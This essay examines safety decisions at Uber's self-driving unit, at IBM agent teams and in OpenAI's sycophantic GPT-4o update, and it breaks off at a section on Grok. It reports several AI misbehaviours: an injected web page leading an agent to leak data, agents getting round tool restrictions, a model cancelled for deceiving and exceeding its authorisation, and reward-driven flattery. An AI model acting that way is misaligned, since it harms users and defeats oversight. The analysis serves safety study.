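The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the two companies, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to switch off Volvo's systems, so Uber's engineers could not have made this decision alone.

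Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

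After the collision, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Both systems were running together when road tests resumed nine months later. The conflict between them was a real engineering problem, but the companies could solve it once they made doing so a condition of driving.

### From two operators to one

Until the fall of 2017, each test car carried two employees. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and the company gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that the change was an "operational decision" that let it put more test cars on the road.

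More cars meant more miles, and miles driven was one of the measures the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, wanted to show Khosrowshahi, according to employees and documents cited in a later Business Insider article. Some staff objected that the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. One engineer compared it to looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

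After the collision, Uber's internal auditors recommended a formal process for approving and testing changes to the tablet's design before they reached the whole fleet, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The recommendation suggests that any review of the tablet used to justify the switch was informal.

A few days before the collision, a manager in the self-driving division sent executives an 890-word email warning them about safety problems, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

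### Who was responsible for the whole

The unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations also had that duty but had no background in safety management. The NTSB's report on operations notes that the unit had a technical "System Safety" team, but neither that report nor the final one mentions a safety review of the missing goal, the braking pause, the disabled Volvo systems or the single operator before these took effect.

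Each of these choices was easier to defend if an attentive person sat behind the wheel, but together they left that person as the only protection. Every car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked whether its operators were attentive. Supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos.

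Nobody outside the company filled the gap. Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, and the federal government only invited developers to describe their safety measures.

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the collision and commissioned an outside review in addition to its own audit. It resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at a maximum of 25 mph. By then its engineers had changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk and to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed. They had also removed the pause and allowed the car to brake hard to make a collision less severe. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. A separate safety department,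 led by a newly hired specialist, took over operational safety and training, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

Uber ran the data from the collision through its September 2018 software. In this simulation, the car classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms, but it was testing at 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the engineers' worry was unfounded at 45 mph. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber had planned some changes before the collision but does not identify them.

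### The operator's share

Many employees blamed Vasquez, and the case against her is strong. All test software fails sometimes, which is why Uber employed operators. She knew the company banned phones, yet she looked down toward hers for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the collision. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she had not.

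The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with "automation complacency" as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight as factors. Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times. Research in aviation, shipping and industry has consistently found that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, so Uber could have expected some of its operators to lapse.

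This ranking had no legal force. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog (2019) reported. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. No jury weighed her share of the responsibility against the company's. Khosrowshahi accepted some of the responsibility at a staff meeting in 2018, according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

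Uber expected to need four or five years to put a full safety management system in place, but before then, in December 2020, it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. Earlier that year, after the company had spent about $2.5 billion, a manager wrote to Khosrowshahi that the car still struggled with "simple routes and simple maneuvers", according to a report by The Information excerpted in Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*.

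## Permissions and formats: 35 developers of AI agents at IBM

AI agents use a language model to carry out tasks by calling outside tools. Their developers decide which databases an agent can read and which actions need approval, choices similar to those behind Uber's braking rules. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who built agents for areas such as customer support, information technology and banking. The study fills part of the gap that Deng and colleagues noted in research on generative AI.

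### How the researchers asked about risk

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They described their product and picked the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, which included privacy, fairness and accountability. They then rated how relevant various risks under those principles were to their product. In the roughly hour-long interview, the researchers asked when the team had last discussed each kind of risk.

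Each developer also ranked five risks by importance and explained the order. The researchers chose the five at random from the risks that developer had rated as relevant, so the exercise shows developers' reasons better than their overall priorities. For example, a developer who had not picked fairness as a principle never had to weigh a fairness risk against the others.

Finally, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls go between the risk and the consequences. For the electricity company's assistant, the risk might be that it disconnects the wrong household. A misread account number would be a cause, and a human check of the number would be a preventive control. A family without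 heating would be a consequence, and a fast way to reconnect them would be a protective control.

These exercises get closer to daily work than a general question about safety, but the answers are still developers' own accounts, all from one company. The researchers recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, so the group is probably more aware of those risks than most developers. Three of the six authors worked at IBM during the study and coded the interviews, although they developed the themes with the outside authors. The researchers did not assess how well IBM's AI Ethics Board and AI governance software covered agents. Even where the interviews can show that developers dealt with a risk through design, they cannot show that the board overlooked it.

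### Making agents less agentic

Fifteen of the 35 developers made their agents less adaptable, the most commonly reported kind of measure. One had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, and found that the results became harder to repeat. The agent now follows a predefined workflow. Others hard-coded some of their agents' recommendations or limited the format of their responses.

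A response format determines what an agent can tell people. If the electricity company's assistant has to choose from 20 approved replies, it can't promise a refund the company doesn't owe, but it also can't tell a customer on a ventilator where to find emergency power unless somebody wrote that reply.

Eight developers limited the tools an agent could use or what it could do with them. One team defined each tool narrowly enough to leave little doubt about its purpose, and another tried to let users undo whatever the agent did. Nine used access control, for example by giving the agent the same data rights as the person using it, so that employees could not use it to read files they weren't allowed to see. Eleven filtered the data going into or out of the agent, in some cases by replacing personal details with dummy data. Seven had users confirm or revise the agent's actions, and five gave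 the agent easier or narrower tasks. Because each developer analyzed only one risk, these counts probably understate how common the measures are.

Fourteen developers added checks on the agent's work, sometimes in addition to these measures. A second model often did the checking. But 17 worried that such controls were inconsistent, since many of the controls also ran on language models. One pointed out that a second model added "another point of failure".

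Lee and colleagues see a conflict here, because companies make a product more agentic to make it useful, and their developers then make it less agentic to reduce the risk. Most of the measures are also ordinary parts of building software, such as a list of tools, access rights or an output format. A developer can change them without starting a project that anyone would call safety work.

Developers elsewhere work in much the same way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 agents through interviews and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. For 16 of the 20 agents, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Two of the paper's authors work at IBM Research, but the systems came from many organizations and 26 fields.

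The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents mainly to make them reliable. They put correct results ahead of security, which they got indirectly through choices such as letting an agent read data but not change it. This works well while reliability and security call for the same restrictions, but with better models they may not. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents at 12 organizations and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee described how rules and workarounds that had helped a weak model became "shackles" for a stronger one. A team might therefore drop a fixed workflow once a new model is reliable without it, even if the workflow also prevented leaks. This is an inference from the two studies, but it is a reason to record why each restriction exists.

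### One sales agent and two tools

One of the IBM developers, who worked on an agent for sales and marketing, gave an example of a safety decision made in a permission setting. If a sales database held confidential data and the company had not approved Google Search to receive it, the agent would never use the two tools together.

For example, a salesperson at an oven maker might ask such an agent for a briefing before meeting a bakery chain. The database contains the chain's contract, the discount under negotiation and a note that the chain has said in confidence that it will close its Ohio plant. If the rule is in place, the agent writes the briefing from the database, and the salesperson looks up the news separately.

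Now a product manager wants the briefings to include news, so an engineer removes the rule. The agent reads the note and searches the web for the chain's name together with "Ohio plant closure", because a specific query finds better results. The search company now has the secret in its logs. Nobody attacked the agent, and the briefing is better, so the change would raise its score on a quality test.

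The team has several other options, and they protect against different things.

| Permission setting | Can the note reach the search company? | What the salesperson loses |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools allowed, no further limits | Yes | Nothing |
| Agent has the salesperson's own data rights | Yes, because the salesperson may read the note | Nothing |
| Database tool returns only names and meeting dates | No | Contract details in the briefing |
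| Search tool accepts only a company name | No | More specific news |
| Salesperson approves every search | Yes, if the salesperson misses the problem | Time |
| Agent never combines the tools | No | News in the briefing |

Giving the agent the same rights as the user is sensible, and would stop it from showing this salesperson a colleague's confidential accounts. But it wouldn't control where information goes after the agent has read it. A database tool limited to the records the agent needs would help more. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to systems that use MCP, describes a typical fault in which a sales tool can retrieve any record when the agent needs only one type.

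The risk grows further if the agent is allowed to open any web address as well as search. A hostile page could contain a hidden instruction to open an address with the bakery chain's discount written into it, and the owner of that address could read the discount in the server's records. *MCP-38* also includes this kind of unrestricted access among its examples.

An easier option is to write in the system prompt that the agent must not put confidential information into searches. IBM's developers typically relied on such written policies, but eight of them worried that an agent might violate one. One said, "the constraints are not really constraints." *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested written limits on tool use with three models and 200 tasks designed to induce violations. The models used forbidden tools in 4 to 37% of cases. When the researchers hid the tools instead, the models couldn't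 call them, and the rate fell to zero. The failure rate in ordinary use may be lower, but Lyu and colleagues heard of a real product in which an agent wrote scripts for nearly an hour before getting around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In their survey, 81% of respondents rated enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt as effective.

Asking the salesperson to approve each search invites automation complacency, as Uber's reliance on Vasquez did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent. Participants had approved most of the actions in which the agent succeeded in overstepping its task. Those who wrote rules in advance did no better. Their rules mostly required the agent to ask, which returned the decision to the same person.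 For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. A permission system that learns from a tired user's clicks would then treat the fatigue as a preference.

### What moved a risk up or down the list

When the IBM developers explained their rankings, 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned whether people would adopt the product, and 12 mentioned failures after release. Eleven considered the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations, and nine considered the wishes of clients or other business goals. Some also gave a risk more weight when they did not know how to reduce it. One ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways.

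These are commercial considerations, but they often favor safety. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards said that mistakes were "not tolerable for this product" because they could break regulations and cost users a lot of money. Another ranked the exposure of personal data near the top because clients always asked about it.

The method works less well for harms that neither clients nor regulators raise. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid less attention to effects such as job losses and end users' privacy. But 14 developers were concerned that an agent might leak intellectual property or personal information, and they seem to have taken privacy seriously where a leak threatened the product or a client relationship. The risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust was less commercially urgent, and one developer placed it "much longer along the road map,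 not right now".

Developers had to weigh even risks near the top of the list against other work. Twenty-two said that reducing risks added engineering work, both to build the controls and to maintain them as new attacks appeared. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. These numbers count the developers who raised each obstacle and don't measure how often it determined the decision. The sales agent involves a similar trade-off, because a team that forbids the two tools to work together gives up better briefings, which every user would notice, to prevent a leak that the team might never discover.

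Builders of software agents gave Lyu and colleagues a similar account. One said that everyone knew an agent without enough safeguards was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed" and deal with problems as they occur. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their main development challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The low figure for governance suggests that most of the other 97% would come across a safety problem while working on something else. It doesn't mean that they ignored harm, because reliability is part of safety.

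### Risks in somebody else's component

Fifteen of the IBM developers described risks they did not fully control, either because another team had built the component or because they considered the risk outside their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw. The team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Another developer worked on a system that combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to tell who was responsible when an action failed.

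The developer of the credit card agent, who had called mistakes intolerable, said that making results reproducible was a technical job only up to a point. Beyond that, the developer said, it was "the organization's responsibility", and regulatory concerns were somebody else's job. These views are compatible, since a person can rank a risk highly and still think that a colleague should deal with it.

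Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found the same attitude before agents became common. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies and universities and in open-source projects. Most software is built from modules, self-contained parts that a developer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modules let many people work on a large system at once, but Widder and Nafus argue that working this way also teaches developers to treat whatever lies outside their module, including the people it affects, as somebody else's work.

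The interviewees could all name someone better placed to deal with possible harms, usually with some justification. One had built a demonstration of machine translation from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was open source. He also didn't think correcting biased translations was his job, because the next engineer to use his work would know about bias and the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A researcher who developed general methods for improving models saw nothing specific to worry about, since any harm would depend on how others used the methods.

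Formal review didn't necessarily bring these views together. One engineer who had to fill in an ethics assessment was confused by questions about the wider product and business, which seemed to go beyond an engineer's authority. Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors. A user researcher who talked to customers thought he might have given better answers than an engineer, but filling in the form wasn't his role.

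Engineers often look to product managers for such decisions. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about their use of generative AI. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by the leadership, not as gatekeepers with independent authority over ethical questions. Many were unsure what responsible use required or who was accountable for it. An engineer may therefore leave a decision to a product manager who is waiting for guidance from the leadership.

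Someone has to be responsible for how tools work together, because the leak in the sales example comes from combining two tools that may each work exactly as their builders intended. Nobody at Uber had that kind of responsibility for the test car as a whole. There are still reasonable arguments for this division of labor. The person who writes a search tool can't foresee every database that somebody will connect to it, and a company where everyone was responsible for everything would get little done.

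Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward. A company could keep the modules but specify who documents which risks, and pass that record along with the software. It could strengthen the links between modules, for instance by having customers question suppliers and write obligations into contracts. Or it could give up modular development and build each system with the people it will affect, which would be slower and harder to expand. They also found that engineers can sometimes act within their own module. One team left out parts of a face-detection tool that would have made it easy to identify individuals. Others could still add that ability, but would have to build it themselves.

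These interviews record what people believed about responsibility. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured a similar gap in software. In MCP, a tool server provides the tools and a host application runs the agent. Either side can ask the user before a destructive action, such as deleting records or moving money. The standard recommends that a human be able to refuse, but it doesn't require either side to ask.

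The researchers examined 1,000 collections of server code and estimated that 90% of the destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications among these hosts and found that nothing enforced human approval in 61% of the pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications reduced the figure to 48%. One server skipped its own confirmation step because its developer expected the host to require one. Most of the developer kits offered a way to add approval but left it to whoever built the application.

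These figures describe default settings, which a careful company can change, but they show what happens when a team makes no decision. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every host asked for approval unless a tool's label marked it as safe, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 61% to about 5%. But users would also face far more needless approval requests. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which the application asked would rise from about a third to 83%, making the fatigue that Salerno and colleagues describe more likely.

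A permission can also change after a team has settled it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that almost all hosts automatically accept new tools when a server adds them. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, runs a server with more than 90 tools. If an update added one that deletes a code repository, connected agents could use it without anyone on the product team deciding to allow it. The model can also change without a decision by the team. Lyu and colleagues heard from developers whose agents behaved differently after the provider updated the model, although the team had not changed its own code, prompts or tools.

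## Launch criteria: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Companies that build on a licensed model rarely learn how the developer approved an update to it. OpenAI described one such approval in unusual detail after it proved to be a mistake. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within four days it began withdrawing the update because the model's responses were sycophantic, meaning that they pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness.

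OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the post-mortem of May 2, describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's permission and others anonymously. Unlike Uber's self-driving unit, OpenAI had several layers of testing, and some testers noticed before the release that something was wrong.

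### A reward for pleasing users

For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which several weighted reward signals score its responses on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.

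For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose a user asks whether a cafe that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea. (Someone asked ChatGPT this as a joke after the update, and it replied that the idea "has potential".) The model might write an honest reply or a flattering one.

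| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score from the thumbs signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with weights of 70% primary, 30% thumbs | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Total with weights of 50% primary, 50% thumbs | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favors the honest reply when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry 30% of the weight, but the flattering one when they carry 50%, even though the primary signal's scores for the two replies haven't changed. The switch comes at 37.5%, a number that wouldn't stand out in a configuration file. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

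The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technology officials, cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted this message. According to Fortune (2025), it included the instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking."

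OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), found that an internal shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and greatly increased the model's use. The blogger ziyunli, in a post with the same title, quotes further passages from the report that describe how ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two responses, and how engineers trained the model on the choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because the model was popular, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

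### Which tests could stop the launch

OpenAI's staff examine a candidate model in several ways. The table follows the post-mortem's description of the process as of April 2025.

| Review step | What it covers | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Evidence of how useful the model is |
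| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Advice |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by a malicious user, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Blocking |
| Tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception | How often the model misleads people | Mostly a record of progress |
| Frontier risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior) | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and other severe or new risks | Part of the safety review, for the most advanced models and risky new products |
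| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between two responses, and usage | Evidence of whether users like the model |

No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had ruled it out in its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. The blocking tests mostly dealt with people who try to misuse a model, whereas the users in this case meant no harm and the model was too eager to please them. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

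### Version HH

The engineers had built many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. The share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

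HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH anyway. In the post-mortem, the company writes that it had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because the users who tried the model had liked it, and now calls this the wrong decision. Neither account names who made the decision. OpenAI writes "we", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that Turley personally approved the release. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed who had authorized it as an open question.

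The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. In the Times's account, the team had recognized the problem and was discussing it by name. If that is right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about something its own rules prohibited. Both accounts could be partly true, since a discussion on Slack may never have reached the people who decided to launch. The employees were recalling an embarrassing episode in which having had doubts made them look good, and the company had a reason to describe those doubts as vague.

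The decision was also easier to defend at the time than it is now. The offline tests and the A/B test both favored a launch, and a tester who dislikes a model's tone may have different tastes from the public. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raised concerns that proved unfounded. But the A/B test could not resolve Model Behavior's objection, because it showed only that people liked HH, and the team was worried about why they liked it. The company apparently had no rule set in advance for what to do when ratings and expert judgment conflicted.

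### What an A/B test can detect

OpenAI has disclosed only that a "small number" of users tried HH. A hypothetical example shows what a small test can miss. Suppose 10,000 people get the old version and 10,000 get the new one, and on a given day 50% of the first group and 52% of the second return. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.7 percentage points. The rise is about 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, so the product team has good reason to believe that the new version brings people back.

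Now suppose the new version also makes a serious mental health problem more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published later, in October 2025, estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but the example uses the figure as a starting rate. At that rate, about 7 people in the first group would show such signs. If the new version increased the number by half, the second group would have 10.5 on average. That difference is only about 0.8 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would affect about 175,000 more people.

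Even this assumes that OpenAI can identify the 7 people. If an automated detector wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, each group would have about 100 false cases. The usual A/B measures would not help either. The harm could look like a success on them, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about a delusion every day is a returning user and may well give its replies a thumbs-up.

A bigger test would reduce the noise. With perfect detection and about 115,000 people in each group, the increase in harm would stand out as clearly as the rise in return visits did with 10,000. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a test that size would expose many more of them to a possibly harmful model. The company also tests for rare problems offline, using deliberately difficult conversations instead of live users.

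The flattery itself, however, was common enough for users to notice almost immediately, so even a small A/B test could have picked it up if somebody had measured it. OpenAI did measure it a few months later, in early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

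### Rolling back to version GG

HH reached all users on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." Users soon posted examples of absurd praise and some more worrying responses. In one reported conversation collected by Georgetown Law, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

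By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. In a Tuesday afternoon post quoted by Fortune, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, which it described in its post-mortem as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

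The choice to return to GG attracted far less attention than the launch of HH, but it may have mattered more, because HH was available to everyone for only a few days, whereas GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. The article doesn't link each case to a version of the model, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. Still, returning to GG was safe only if GG was acceptable, and Altman's post suggests it was not entirely.

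### The case for counting return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI argues that time spent and clicks matter less than whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back ..." In the company's view, its interests match its users' because people who find ChatGPT helpful are more likely to subscribe.

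This argument is reasonable, because people do return to tools that work, and counting return visits gives a company less reason to prolong conversations than counting minutes would. ChatGPT's researchers once paid little attention to usage of any kind. Turley told the Times that tracking it was controversial in early 2023 because colleagues cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive.

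But a return visit is a proxy, like the electricity company's "no call within seven days". A student who got help with an essay comes back, and so does someone who has stopped talking to friends because the chatbot is more agreeable. OpenAI had some evidence on this before April. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, OpenAI could not tell from a rise in daily returns whether HH was helping people.

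### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The post-mortem a few days later went further. Its most important promise was to treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as launch-blocking. OpenAI committed to stopping a release on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' judgment, even if the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have stopped HH because of Model Behavior's concern.

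OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

Later documents show that OpenAI kept at least part of the promise about testing. When it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, it discouraged sycophancy directly by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite outside experts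 who agreed that GPT-5 was safer, although one found that it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations. None of this shows that a bad score would have stopped a release. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports the sycophancy results but gives no score at which OpenAI would have held the model back.

In an August memo, OpenAI moved the roughly 14 researchers of Model Behavior, the team that had objected to HH, into Post Training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. Post Training is the larger group that improves models after their initial training. The move could give the researchers more say over reward signals before a model is finished, but it could also make objecting harder, because they now report to the head of the group whose work they check.

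In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback.

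Neither memo shows that OpenAI dropped a safety test or released a model its testers had rejected. But the company set its growth target in much the same terms that had favored HH, so anyone who wanted to delay a popular update would have had to argue against a company-wide goal.

Reward signals continued to produce unintended behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, engineers unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because engineers reused the model's own outputs as training data. Staff first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. By the time they found the cause,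 GPT-5.5 was already in training, and they had to add an instruction to that model's coding tool to suppress the goblins. Harmful behavior encouraged by a reward signal could spread in the same way and might be harder to spot.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that a model's behavior can now block a launch. The company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one on staying within the scope of what users had authorized and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The decision fits OpenAI's promise to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a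 launch. However, an agent that exceeds its permissions is a more obvious danger than an overly flattering chatbot that users like, and OpenAI has not publicly reported holding back a model for being too flattering.

GPT-4o itself remained available to some users until February 2026. When OpenAI announced its retirement, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of these users objected that the newer model's safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the old one.

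### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Edits to a system prompt usually affect a model less than training does, but two edits in 2025 drastically changed the behavior of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

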